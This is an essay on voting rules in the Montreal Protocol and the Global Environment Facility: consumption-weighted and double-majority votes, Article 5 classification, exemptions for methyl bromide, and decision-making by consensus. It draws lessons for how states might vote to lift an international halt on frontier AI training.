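Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven states had ratified it, and those states had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. States that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked the Protocol by not ratifying it. The condition presumably reassured governments that they would not give up CFCs while their main competitors carried on. Enough states ratified in time for the Protocol to enter into force on the planned date, 1 January 1989.

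Consumption counted again when the parties wanted to adjust the controls. Under Article 2, paragraph 9(c), they had to seek consensus first. If they failed, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of all the parties' consumption, according to the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2*. The decision then bound every party, including those that had voted against it, normally six months after official notice, so a veto over adjustments was worth having. An amendment, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it.

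A party that abstained was left out of the count of parties, as in the Multilateral Fund, but its consumption still counted against the proposal, as an abstaining donor's money does in the GEF.

Paragraph 4 of the same article came closest to a vote on lifting a restriction. It required each party to cut its CFC consumption to half the 1986 level from July 1998. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for two-thirds of all the parties' CFC consumption, decided otherwise. They also had to take account of the treaty's scientific assessments. The heavy users were too few to cancel the cut by themselves, however much they consumed, and the small users could not cancel it without them. Parties with just over a third of consumption could keep the cut in force even if all the others wanted to drop it.

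That high threshold also made the cut harder to strengthen. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*, the chairman of the group drafting the London texts advised in March 1990 that replacing paragraph 4 with a stricter schedule would need the support of parties accounting for two-thirds of consumption, while other adjustments needed only half.

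### From consumption to two groups

The same report contains two alternative drafts of paragraph 9(c). One kept the consumption test and also required a two-thirds majority of the Article 5 parties voting, so just over a third of them could have blocked an adjustment. The other deleted the test without replacing it.

The parties adopted neither. UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), the text they agreed in London, replaced the consumption test with two separate majorities, one of the Article 5 parties voting and one of the other parties voting. UNEP's current *Article 2* has the same rule.

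| Decision | Count of states | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the 1987 treaty into force | 11 ratifications | Two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 |
| Cancelling the 50 percent cut in CFCs (1987) | Two-thirds of parties voting | Two-thirds of the parties' CFC consumption |
| Adjusting controls (1987) | Two-thirds of parties voting | Half of the parties' consumption |
| Adjusting controls (first draft, March 1990) | Two-thirds of parties voting | Half of consumption, and two-thirds of Article 5 parties voting |
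| Adjusting controls (second draft, March 1990) | Two-thirds of parties voting | None |
| Adjusting controls (London, 1990) | Two-thirds of parties voting | A majority of each group voting |
| Bringing the London Amendment into force | 20 ratifications | None |

Developed countries had good reason to refuse the second draft. At most 24 of the 54 parties at the London meeting were developing countries, but most of the 42 non-parties attending were too, and the treaty needed them to join. Under a plain two-thirds vote, these new members could eventually have helped to outvote the developed countries. The group majority prevents that. Article 5 parties also gave something up, because blocking an adjustment takes half of their votes under the London text and would have taken only a third under the first draft.

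The heaviest users lost the most voting power. In 1987, a few countries with more than half of the parties' consumption could block an adjustment by themselves. Since London, they have needed the support of half of the non-Article 5 parties voting, most of which are much smaller users. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that the change made it easier for the parties to set policy without the consent of some important actors.

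Consumption would also have become a worse basis for voting weight as the treaty succeeded. Suppose developed countries use 900 tonnes of a chemical and developing countries use 100. If developed countries then stop, as the treaty requires, while developing countries use their extra time to increase to 150 tonnes, developing countries would have all the voting weight. Something like this happened with the original chemicals. Developed countries had to give up CFCs by 1996, while developing countries faced only a per-person ceiling until their total use was frozen in July 1999. By then China was making 90 percent of the world's halons, according to DeSombre.

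Under the 1987 rule, countries that stopped using the controlled chemicals first would have lost influence to those that continued, and a country could have gained voting weight by using more. The parties later controlled other chemicals that developed countries still used, which would have slowed this shift but not prevented it. The developed countries gave up a veto that was likely to pass to developing countries within about a decade. They may not have foreseen this, since the London schedule still allowed them some CFCs until 2000.

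### The London bargain

India and China attended the London meeting without having joined the treaty. Both used little of the controlled chemicals per person, but DeSombre cites an estimate that together they would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. The treaty's ban on trade in the chemicals with non-parties put little pressure on them, because they could make their own. They might also have supplied other countries outside the treaty.

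They and other developing countries wanted money, technology and control over how the money was spent. Several told the meeting they couldn't keep to the treaty's deadlines without more help. One wanted the technology for free. Another complained that developed countries passed laws against exporting harmful technology but said they couldn't guarantee the transfer of safe technology, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

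The United States at first opposed any fund because it feared setting a precedent for more expensive environmental problems, as Gallagher explained in the *Houston Journal of International Law* in 1991. Governments also disagreed about whether contributions should be compulsory, whether they should come on top of existing aid, and who should run the fund. Donors wanted a large role for the World Bank, while some developing countries wanted UNEP to run the fund alone.

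The settlement gave each side part of what it wanted. Developed countries accepted compulsory contributions in addition to existing aid. The Bank got a role in carrying out projects, but under a committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries. Developed countries also promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, but did not guarantee the transfer. The amendment also provided that the fund did not prejudice arrangements for other environmental issues.

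Some governments had proposed basing contributions on 1986 consumption, so that the biggest polluters would pay the most. The parties chose the UN scale instead, after which consumption determined neither votes on the controls nor payments to the fund.

In return, the developed countries got a stricter treaty with a much better chance of including the largest future users. All parties agreed to phase out CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform, a solvent, by 2005, with ten more years for Article 5 parties. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if countries such as India and China joined. One study had estimated that $240–300 million would be needed for those three years. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million, and India joined in 1992.

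The Article 5 parties also secured some protection in case the money didn't arrive. The amendment acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on the promised finance and technology. If a developing country reports that it can't comply because the help has been inadequate, the other parties cannot start proceedings against it until their next meeting. That meeting decides what to do by the same two-group vote, so developed countries can't dismiss the complaint by themselves.

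It is hard to say how much the new voting rules contributed to this outcome. DeSombre credits the fund's double majority with helping to convince each group that the other could not decide alone. In London, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns, but her recorded statement does not mention voting. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* identifies access to the fund as a major reason China ratified. Money was probably the main inducement, and equal votes made it more credible that recipients would have a say in how it was spent.

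### Essential uses

The London schedule banned some chemicals before every user had a replacement. The parties therefore gave themselves the power to permit any halon production or consumption needed for "essential uses for which no adequate alternatives are available". A bracketed provision in the March draft would have limited this to 5 percent of a country's 1986 level. The final text had no limit, and the parties instead agreed to identify any essential uses by January 1993 and to review their decision at later meetings.

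In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties set up a procedure for exemption applications and extended the exemption to other chemicals. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative. Even then, a country may make new supplies only if stocks and recycled material fall short. Asthma inhalers became the main exempted use of CFCs. DeSombre reports that the parties refused a number of applications and upheld their refusals.

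Under the London text, a developed country could keep making CFCs after 2000 without applying for permission, up to 15 percent of its 1986 production, to supply the basic domestic needs of Article 5 parties. This allowance protected countries with later deadlines from shortages, but it complicated enforcement. DeSombre points out that inspectors can't treat the presence of a chemical as proof of a crime when some production is still legal. Industry estimates suggested that smugglers may have supplied up to a fifth of the CFCs in use in the 1990s.

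### Methyl bromide and the dispute of 2003–2005

The hardest argument over exemptions concerned methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1995 the parties agreed, in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties relating to controlled substances in Annexes C and E*, that developed countries would halve their use from 2005, compared with 1991. Two years later they replaced this target with a complete ban from the same date, except for uses they agreed were critical. To get an exemption, a country had to show that losing the gas would cause significant market disruption and that users had no feasible alternative.

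The United States applied for an exemption to use about 9,900 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, or 39 percent of its 1991 level. The limit for 2003 and 2004 was 30 percent, so American use could have risen in the year the ban began. A technical committee under the treaty's expert panel reviewed each country's application and recommended amounts, but it could not settle whether an exemption should be allowed to reverse a reduction already made. The parties failed to agree in Nairobi in November 2003 and called the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history.

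At that meeting, held in Montreal in March 2004, the parties approved about 8,900 tonnes for the United States, or 35 percent of its 1991 level. New production could not exceed 30 percent of the 1991 level, and the rest of the exemption had to come from stocks. The exemption covered one year, although the United States had wanted a longer one. The parties needed a second extraordinary meeting in July 2005 to finish allocating exemptions for 2006.

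Later requests fell steeply as growers adopted other fumigants and methods. For 2016, the last year for which the United States sought an exemption, the parties approved about 235 tonnes. Annual approval helped, because applicants had to show each time that they still lacked an alternative. But the ban has never covered methyl bromide for quarantine or for treating goods shortly before shipment, so countries can continue those uses indefinitely without approval.

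### The majority for an exemption

The exemption clauses leave the decision to "the Parties" and don't specify a majority, so the treaty's ordinary two-thirds requirement most likely applies, without the group majorities. The negotiators in London wrote the two-group vote into the rules for adjusting controls, running the fund and handling developing countries' complaints about inadequate help, but not into the clause on essential uses, which they adopted at the same meeting.

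If every party voted, the Article 5 parties could approve or refuse an exemption by themselves, while the other parties would be too few to do either. This mattered for methyl bromide because the first countries to apply for exemptions were all developed. However, the parties have never tested the rule in a vote.

Relaxing a ban for everyone would be harder. Paragraph 9 covers "adjustments and reductions", so a vote to postpone a deadline or raise a limit would presumably count as an adjustment and need a majority of each group. Removing a chemical from the treaty's lists now requires an amendment, which needs a two-thirds vote and then ratification. The treaty thus sets its lowest voting requirement for the narrowest and shortest relaxation. This is sensible, because the parties can correct a mistaken one-year exemption more easily than a mistaken repeal.

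### How far the precedent applies to an AI halt

The 1987 cancellation clause had the structure that a double majority for lifting an AI halt would need. The restriction was the default, and ending it required a large majority of states and the agreement of the resource holders, in this case the heavy users of CFCs. The parties never cancelled the cut, and they replaced the clause in London in 1990. The best-known adjustments since then have brought deadlines forward. In 1992, for example, the parties moved the developed countries' ban on halons from 2000 to the start of 1994. This record shows that a treaty with a two-group vote can tighten a ban quickly when its members agree. It is little evidence of how the groups would behave if only one of them wanted to end a ban.

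The exemptions are better evidence, because they let states resume or continue something the treaty had banned. They worked partly because the parties could grant them by the tonne. If the parties approved 100 tonnes of methyl bromide too many, the ozone layer would suffer slightly more damage, and they could approve less the following year. An AI halt could allow training up to a fixed amount of computing power, but the danger might not rise in proportion to it. A single training run could produce a model that its developers could not control, or that thieves could copy, and refusing permission for the next run would not undo that.

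Substitutes for CFCs also made the exemptions temporary, although the substitutes were not ready when the treaty began. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, stopped looking for alternatives around 1980 and resumed in 1986, once regulation looked likely. Competitively priced substitutes for some uses appeared in 1988, and fewer users needed exemptions each year after that. An AI halt might similarly push developers towards narrower systems that do some of the same work more safely. But states that want a frontier model for military or commercial advantage would not accept a weaker system instead, so their requests for exemptions might not decline.

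The test for granting permission also differs. The ozone parties consider whether a user still needs a chemical that everyone agrees is harmful, whereas states considering lifting an AI halt would have to judge whether the product is still dangerous. A technical panel would find that much harder to establish than whether strawberry growers have another fumigant.

The methyl bromide procedure would suit a limited exemption from an AI halt better than lifting the halt entirely. A state could apply to train a particular model for a stated purpose, with a fixed amount of computing power and an expiry date. A technical panel could assess the application before the parties decided. Verification would become harder, as it did with CFCs, because inspectors who found a large training run would have to work out whether it was the permitted one.

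## Who belongs to which group, and what gives a vote its weight

Under parity voting, the veto belongs to the group, so a state benefits from it only if enough other members of its group agree with it. A country that imports refrigerants may share a group with the country that makes most of them, and a poor country may share one with a rich oil exporter. The GEF's double weighted majority does not depend on groups, but it requires deciding what should give a state's vote more weight.

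### Becoming an Article 5 party

An Article 5 party must be a developing country whose yearly consumption of the chemicals in the 1987 treaty was below 0.3 kilograms per person, either when it joined or at some point before 1999.

The parties settled the first test at their first meeting, in May 1989, by listing the countries that would count as developing, including China, according to Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989). In 1992 they noted advice to consider each later application individually and adopt no criteria, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7*. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification* lists seven later requests to enter the group, including those of Georgia, South Africa and Turkmenistan, and five requests to leave it, from Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia. All five countries that asked to leave joined the European Union between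 2004 and 2013, and EU law would probably have denied them the later deadlines anyway.

The second test sets a numerical ceiling per person, which lets populous countries use more in total. China had about 1.1 billion people in 1989 and could have used 330,000 tonnes a year without exceeding the ceiling. Singapore, with about three million, would have exceeded it at a little over 900 tonnes. In 1993 the parties placed Singapore outside the group for exceeding the ceiling, along with Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4*. The same decision moved Malta and Bahrain into the group because their figures were below the ceiling. Malta later became one of the five that asked to leave.

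Several of the six countries have since joined the group, presumably after reporting lower consumption. The American government's list of Article 5 parties, reproduced in FindLaw's *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82*, includes Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kuwait held one of the group's seats on the Executive Committee in 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023).

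In 1994 the parties limited what a country could gain by changing groups. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, a country that corrects its consumption figures cannot change groups for the year the correction covers. A developing country that starts outside the Article 5 group and later enters it does not have to pay into the fund, but the parties urge it not to request money for its national programmes unless it started outside only because its data were incomplete. Other late entrants get later deadlines and a vote with the developing countries but little claim on the fund, so they have less reason to adjust their figures.

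### China among the developing countries

In October 2023 the United States proposed moving China out of the Article 5 group. Its representative argued that China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of controlled substances, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023). China would have lost access to the fund and had to contribute to it instead, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *The good news and the bad from the 35th meeting of parties* explains.

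China replied that every change since 1992 had been initiated by the country concerned and that the proposal violated its sovereignty. It also argued that its past emissions, in total and per person, were far smaller than those of developed countries. *MOP 35 Highlights* (Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau agreed that only a country itself could ask to move. Bahrain pointed out that earlier decisions were based on consumption, and Kuwait wanted a wider set of indicators than economic growth. Australia and Canada defended the right of the United States to raise the subject but did not endorse the change. Japan said the fund should take account of changes in countries' economic standing.

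The parties left the item in brackets on the agenda, pending informal talks, and did not resolve it. American law requires the State Department to request the change. After the 2024 meeting, however, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, concluded in *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties* that requesting it was not enough.

The 1993 decision shows that the parties can classify a country from its data without waiting for it to apply. But that decision enforced the consumption ceiling. The United States argued instead that China was no longer a developing country, and the parties had no criteria for judging that. The United States also lacked the votes. If a reclassification needs the ordinary two-thirds majority, most Article 5 parties would have to agree, and some of them could be reclassified next. In 2023 comments published by the archive ToxicDocs,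 European officials observed that Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore also keep Article 5 status, although they are no longer on the OECD's list of aid recipients.

China has only one vote among about 147 Article 5 parties, so it cannot direct the group. Its interests as a producer sometimes differ from those of the other members. In 2024 the treaty's scientists reported that countries' own figures did not account for 75 to 89 percent of estimated emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making certain refrigerants. They estimated that unreported Chinese emissions made up about 20 to 50 percent of the gap, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024). The United States and Canada proposed asking the countries concerned to investigate, and China objected that this framed a global issue as one party's problem. A country that only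 imports refrigerants has no such emissions to explain, but it shares China's interest in later deadlines and in money from the fund, so the grouping still fits on those matters.

### Constituencies in the GEF

The GEF groups its Participants into 32 constituencies, 18 of recipient countries and 14 mainly of non-recipients. The recipient and non-recipient labels do not affect the result of a formal vote, but a country's constituency determines who speaks for it, which matters because the GEF tries to decide by consensus.

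The 18 recipient constituencies include two from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The GEF rules count these two as non-recipients when the Council elects its Co-Chairperson, an office that alternates between recipients and non-recipients, so each side has 16 members in that election.

Switzerland leads a mixed GEF constituency whose other members are recipients, mostly in Central Asia. Some of these recipients, including Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, owe contributions to the Multilateral Fund because they are non-Article 5 parties under the ozone treaty. But in 2023 Tajikistan and Uzbekistan joined Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan in calling these contributions voluntary. Kyrgyzstan, by contrast, applied for developing-country status and held an Article 5 seat on the Fund's committee in 2025.

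A rule based on groups would also have to assign countries that both give and receive funding, such as China and India, to one group, which the GEF's rule does not require.

The rules for choosing a Council member favour the sitting member, who stays if the constituency cannot agree on a successor. The constituency follows the principles of the double weighted majority unless it has chosen another method. Switzerland presumably provides most of the contributions in its constituency, so it could block any successor it disliked.

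*Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009) found that many recipient countries were unhappy with their constituencies. He interviewed 31 of the 32 Council members, a sample of 30 countries without a seat, and GEF staff and agencies. He also sent a questionnaire to every member country, but only 11 percent replied, so the interviews are the better evidence.

In the interviews, 76 percent thought the Council was geographically balanced. But 74 percent of recipient countries were dissatisfied with how constituencies were composed and how they worked, as were 87 percent of those without a Council seat. Some said their constituency was too large and varied to agree on a common position. The Caribbean constituency had 16 countries and the Pacific one had 14. Others complained that their constituency seldom met, that they received little information, or that their Council member ignored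 their needs. In many constituencies, the country with the most votes always kept the seat. The GEF gave each constituency $2,000 for meetings, which did not cover the cost.

Ten constituencies each consisted of a single country. Most of these countries were large donors, but China and Iran also had seats to themselves. Pérez del Castillo recommended reviewing these seats and rotating each of the other seats equally among the members of its constituency. He did not recommend a major change to the Council's structure, and 84 percent of members wanted to keep the same number of seats.

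These percentages come from a fairly small number of countries and are now 17 years old. Since 2024, a government reporting a new Council member has had to confirm that the constituency agreed after consulting all its Participants. The rules still do not require rotation. A dissatisfied country can move to another constituency only if that constituency accepts it and the Council confirms the change.

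Non-frontier states could face the same difficulty in an AI halt. There are too many of them for each to have a seat on a small committee, so most would rely on a representative. Their group might have a veto while most of its members had little influence over its use.

### A fixed list or a measured threshold

A fixed list gives the most influence to the governments that draw it up. After that, it favours the states already on it, since in practice each decides whether to leave. The UN climate convention also uses lists. When its parties added Croatia, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovakia to the list of states with stricter obligations, each of the five had approved its own addition, according to UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*. With a list, everyone knows before a vote which group each state belongs to, and no state can change groups by altering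 its data. But a list goes out of date, and the states with the most to lose from a correction can usually prevent one.

A measured threshold moves states between groups as their circumstances change, without anyone having to accuse a country of being in the wrong group. But it gives more influence to whoever chooses the measure and whoever reports the figures. Countries have reported HFC-23 emissions far below what scientists detected in the air. If the threshold were based on AI computing power, a state close to it could delay installing chips until after a vote or place them in another country's data centres.

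The choice of measure can matter more than the level of the threshold. If an AI halt agreement grouped countries by computing power per person, as the ozone treaty groups them by consumption per person, a small Gulf state with large data centres would be a resource holder and China might not be. China would be a resource holder if the measure were total computing power. The total is the better measure for an AI halt, because the ability to train a frontier model depends on how many chips a developer can use together.

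An AI halt could combine the two methods. Inspectors would measure computing power once a year, and the resulting list would stand until the next measurement. A change of group would apply only to motions introduced afterwards, so that nobody could redraw the groups to win a vote already under way. Moving a state into the resource holders' group could not require its consent, because a state that preferred the other group would refuse.

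### Weight from past giving or present holdings

The GEF gives donors voting weight for money they have given to a common purpose. Weighting votes on an AI halt by computing power would instead give states influence for keeping the resource that the halt is meant to restrain. The ozone treaty had this problem when it weighted votes by consumption.

Suppose five states belong to an AI halt. A has 40 percent of their combined computing power, B has 30 percent, and C, D and E have 10 percent each. Lifting the halt requires votes from at least 60 percent of the states, which must together hold at least 60 percent of the computing power. These are the same thresholds as in the GEF. A and C together can block the lifting because the other three states hold only 50 percent of the computing power. B and C cannot, because the other three hold exactly 60 percent.

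Now suppose A dismantles half its chips to show that it is serious about the halt. Its share falls to 25 percent, while B's rises to 37.5 percent and those of the other three to 12.5 percent each. A and C can no longer block on this count, because the others have 62.5 percent, but B and C now can. Giving up chips has therefore reduced A's voting power and increased B's, although B gave up nothing.

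An AI halt could instead give a state credit for chips it dismantles or hands over to inspectors, and for money it pays towards verification. This would be closer to the GEF's method, and A would keep its influence in the example. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the rule would have to set how much a chip dismantled years ago still counts. Credit for dismantled chips would also go mainly to the states that had bought the most chips.

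Another option is to freeze the weights at each state's chip holdings on a past date. States could then dismantle chips without losing votes and could not gain votes by buying more. The date would have to be in the past because announcing a future one would encourage states to build up their holdings first.

Weighting votes by the chips each state now holds gives the most weight to the states best able to break the halt, so they have a reason to remain in it. It also encourages states to declare their chips, because undeclared chips earn no votes. However, a chip threshold between the frontier and non-frontier groups could lead a state to hide chips if it expected to have more influence in the non-frontier group.

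### Hard cases in an AI halt

A treaty could define resource holders by where the chips are, who controls them, or who supplies them. The table shows how each definition would probably classify five kinds of state.

| State | Chips on its territory | Chips its own companies control | Supply of advanced chips or the machines to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Resource holder | Resource holder | Unclear |
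| Gulf state hosting foreign data centres | Resource holder | Non-frontier | Non-frontier |
| Netherlands | Non-frontier | Non-frontier | Resource holder |
| Taiwan | Non-frontier | Non-frontier | Resource holder |
| Middle power with a modest national model | Non-frontier | Non-frontier | Non-frontier |

China belongs with the resource holders because it has the computing power and the companies to train highly capable models. A treaty that borrowed the Article 5 list would place it among the non-frontier states. China would probably object to being moved, as it did in 2023. But Article 5 status determines a country's deadlines and access to money as well as its vote, so China had a lot to lose then. It would have less reason to resist if the groups in an AI halt existed only for voting.

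The Gulf state is harder to place. Its government can regulate or seize the data centres, but a foreign company decides what they run, and that company's home government may control the supply of replacement chips. The Gulf state should still sit with the resource holders if the data centres are large enough to train a frontier model. It would earn money from a resumption, and it could use a seat among the non-frontier states to help bring one about. If the rule also weights votes by computing power, it must count each chip only once, for either the host or the owner's home state.

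The Netherlands and Taiwan have little of the computing power, but one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories make most of those chips. An AI halt would probably cost both sales, so they might favour lifting it early. The Netherlands nevertheless belongs with the non-frontier states. If selling equipment made a state a resource holder, the treaty would need a cutoff somewhere in the supply chain, since German and Japanese firms supply the chip industry too.

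Taiwan might not have a vote at all. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its joining separately. A treaty that left it out would need some other arrangement to cover its factories.

A middle power with a modest national model should start in the non-frontier group and move to the frontier group if its computing power passes the threshold. It may have a commercial reason to prolong the halt. If the halt limited only the largest training runs, its developers could catch up while the leaders waited. Its vote against lifting the halt would then protect its companies, whatever the other non-frontier states thought about the danger.

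### How moving one state changes who can block

Suppose twelve states have joined an AI halt. Five are resource holders, including China, and seven are non-frontier states, including a Gulf state with foreign data centres. Every state votes, and lifting the halt requires a majority of each group.

| Grouping | Resource holders needed to lift | Resource holders needed to block | Non-frontier votes needed to lift | Non-frontier votes needed to block |
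|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above (5 and 7) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| China moves to the non-frontier group (4 and 8) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| The Gulf state moves to the resource holders (6 and 6) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If China moves to the non-frontier group, any two of the four remaining resource holders can keep the halt in place, instead of three of five. China then needs three allies in its new group to keep the halt in place, up from two in its old one.

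If the Gulf state moves to the resource holders, any three of the six remaining non-frontier states can block. If it favours lifting the halt and stays with the non-frontier states, its vote is one of the four needed, so supporters have to persuade only three of the other six. Once it moves, they need four of those six.

China's group assignment would matter more in a committee with a fixed number of seats, like the Multilateral Fund's. If China held one of seven non-frontier seats and wanted to lift the halt, it would need only three of the other six members for a majority. If a non-frontier state held that seat instead, supporters would need to persuade four of the seven members. Putting China in the group would make the halt easier to lift, against the interests of the states the group was meant to protect.

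Under the GEF's rule, none of these moves would change the result, because China would count as one state and bring the same computing power whichever group it belonged to. The Gulf data centres would still cause a dispute, because counting their chips for the owner's home state could raise that state's share above the 40 percent it would need to block a decision alone.

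## What the rules do when members decide by consensus

These calculations assume that members vote, but in practice both funds decide by consensus. Pérez del Castillo wrote in his 2009 evaluation that the GEF's Council "has never resorted to voting", yet he thought the weighted votes still had a large influence on its decisions. If he was right, a double majority can protect both sides even if no one calls a vote. Otherwise, members are protected by their power to withhold consensus, and the thresholds hardly matter.

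### The voting record

A formal vote in the GEF would be easy to find, because the Council's public summary must list how each Participant voted. In June 2020 the Council approved 68 projects and programmes and several budgets, and appointed a new chief executive. GEF's *Summary of the Chair* (2020) lists no votes on any of these decisions. Before the December 2025 meeting, GEF (2025) still described the Council as deciding by consensus. Members may have held a roll call at some meeting in between, but it would have been the first in the GEF's history, and the GEF would probably have changed how it describes the Council.

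The choice of a chief executive is the decision most likely to force a vote, since only one candidate can win. The Council appointed Monique Barbut unanimously in 2006, according to GEF's *Chief Executive Officer and Chairperson, Global Environment Facility*. It also chose Naoko Ishii unanimously six years later, according to IISD's *Forty-second Meeting of the Global Environment Facility Council (GEF)* (2012). Her second term followed "careful consultations among all GEF constituencies", the Council's co-chair said in EnviroNews Nigeria's *Naoko Ishii reappointed head of Global Environment Facility*. Carlos Manuel Rodríguez succeeded her in 2020 and left abruptly in December 2025. GEF reports that the Council named an interim replacement and later selected Diego Mesa Puyo, after one of its committees ran the search. It is less clear whether that last choice was unanimous.

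A unanimous final decision is weak evidence of how close the contest was. A government whose candidate has fallen behind has good reason to back the likely winner, because the new chief executive will run the fund for four years. It might do so because it has counted the votes and expects to lose, or only because it wants to be on good terms with the winner.

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee also appears to have decided by consensus at all of its nearly one hundred meetings. This is less certain than for the full Meeting of the Parties, which the Ozone Secretariat says has always reached consensus.

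### How an unused vote could matter

The five-state fund from the beginning shows how the two explanations differ. A has contributed $40 of every $100, B $30, and C, D and E $10 each. Suppose everyone except D supports a project. If the project needs D's consent, D can block it until D gets what it wants. But if the others can call a vote, they will win with four of the five states and $90 of every $100 contributed, so D can expect only a small concession for making the vote unnecessary.

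Now suppose A and C object. Together they can defeat the project in a vote, so it needs the agreement of at least one of them whether or not anybody votes. We can't learn from this kind of dispute whether the voting rule matters, only from disputes in which a member objects but would lose a vote.

*Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton 2010) argues that states bargain in "the shadow of the vote", meaning that they know who would win a vote if the talks failed and settle accordingly. States that expect to lose votes should therefore ask for consensus, whether they are strong or weak. Developing countries would want it in the World Bank, where members that contribute more money have more votes, and rich countries would want it wherever each state has one vote.

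Rich countries wanted decisions made by consensus at the UN negotiations on the law of the sea in the 1970s. Developing countries had a large majority and preferred to decide by simple majority. The industrial countries refused to negotiate on those terms, and developing countries gave way because a treaty without the main maritime powers would have been worth little. Under the compromise, the conference could vote on a text only after two-thirds of the members had agreed that the search for consensus had failed.

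Lockwood Payton also collected the voting rules of international organisations founded after 1943 and found 102 with a rule other than unanimity. Only 18 of these also wrote consensus into their founding documents, among them the GEF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Of the 18, 78 percent had at least one major power among their founders, compared with 59 percent of the other 84. She expected a difference in this direction, because major powers should favour consensus where they would otherwise be outnumbered and have little reason to oppose it elsewhere. But three or four organisations account for the whole difference, and it is not statistically significant.

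Her data concern who writes consensus into a charter, so they can't show whether an unused voting rule changes what an organisation decides. Under the GEF's double weighted majority, neither donors nor developing countries can win a vote alone, so both had a reason to want consensus. She classes the GEF simply as an organisation with weighted votes, which would make developing countries the likely losers and the only side with that reason.

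The WTO is a difficult case for the idea that voting rules shape bargaining even when no vote is held. Its members, most of them developing countries, have one vote each and can decide by simple majority. Yet they have relied on consensus, and their decisions have tended to reflect the interests of the large trading powers. Threatening to call a vote gives members little leverage if the losers could ignore the result or retaliate against the winners.

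Even so, the threat had some force under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. In the 1980s a group of developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on starting a new round of trade talks. The United States, Japan and the European Community would probably have lost a vote, and agreed to renegotiate the agenda.

### Opposing a project without stopping it

Organisations also differ on what breaks a consensus. In the WTO, members have reached consensus if nobody present formally objects. The UN General Assembly once held a recorded vote on a resolution that no state opposed; 146 voted in favour and five abstained. In the GEF, the chairs judge when members have reached consensus, and Pérez del Castillo suggested that consensus could mean anything from unanimity to a simple majority.

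The Council's 2020 records show how far its practice has moved from unanimity. That June it approved a work programme worth $645.4 million in a single decision. The United States opposed nine of the projects and programmes in it, citing its policies on human trafficking, human rights, state sponsors of terrorism and other matters, and abstained on a tenth. According to a footnote, the United States "therefore does not join" a decision to support the nine. The Council approved all of them anyway, including $25 million for cleaner iron and steel production in China. In December the United States opposed six more projects in China, one in Cuba and one in Nicaragua in the same way, according to GEF's *Summary of the Chair* (2023).

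If consensus gave each member a veto, the United States could have blocked these projects alone. In a formal vote it would probably have needed allies to block them, so the Council did what it would probably have done after a vote. But the United States may not have been trying to block the projects. The footnotes refer to standing American policies on aid to particular governments, and the American representative may only have needed to record the opposition.

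The United States was more successful at the Green Climate Fund, a separate fund for climate projects whose board then had no agreed way to vote when consensus failed. In October 2018, the United States blocked a Chinese bid there for a green development loan, and the board repeatedly postponed policy decisions because it lacked consensus. This account comes from Climate Finance Advisory's *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019), a blog post that appears to reproduce a news article. According to the post, representatives of vulnerable countries also joined those of rich countries in asking for a faster way to decide, while emerging economies resisted.

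The United States opposed Chinese projects in both funds but stopped one only in the fund where nobody could call a vote. This is what one would expect if the GEF's unused voting rule weakens lone objectors. However, these are only two cases, and the United States may have cared more about the loan.

### China and the wildlife sanctuary in Bhutan

China's objection at the June 2020 meeting is a better test, because China apparently wanted the Council to act differently. The Council was considering $16.9 million to expand a global wildlife programme, with work in Bhutan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa. According to unnamed sources quoted by StratNews Global, the Chinese member objected that the Sakteng Wildlife Sanctuary in eastern Bhutan lay in territory disputed between the two countries. The GEF's secretariat replied that the sanctuary was within Bhutan's sovereign territory.

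The dispute then turned to the wording of the record. The Quint reports that the draft summary recorded China as abstaining, that most Council members supported Bhutan, and that Bhutan later sent the Council a formal letter rejecting the references to its sovereignty. The official summary confirms that the Council approved the programme over China's opposition. It records no vote, so any majority for Bhutan must have been informal. In the final footnote, China "opposes and does not join the Council decision on this project". That is stronger than an abstention, but the footnote omits China's reasons, mentioning neither the sanctuary nor the border.

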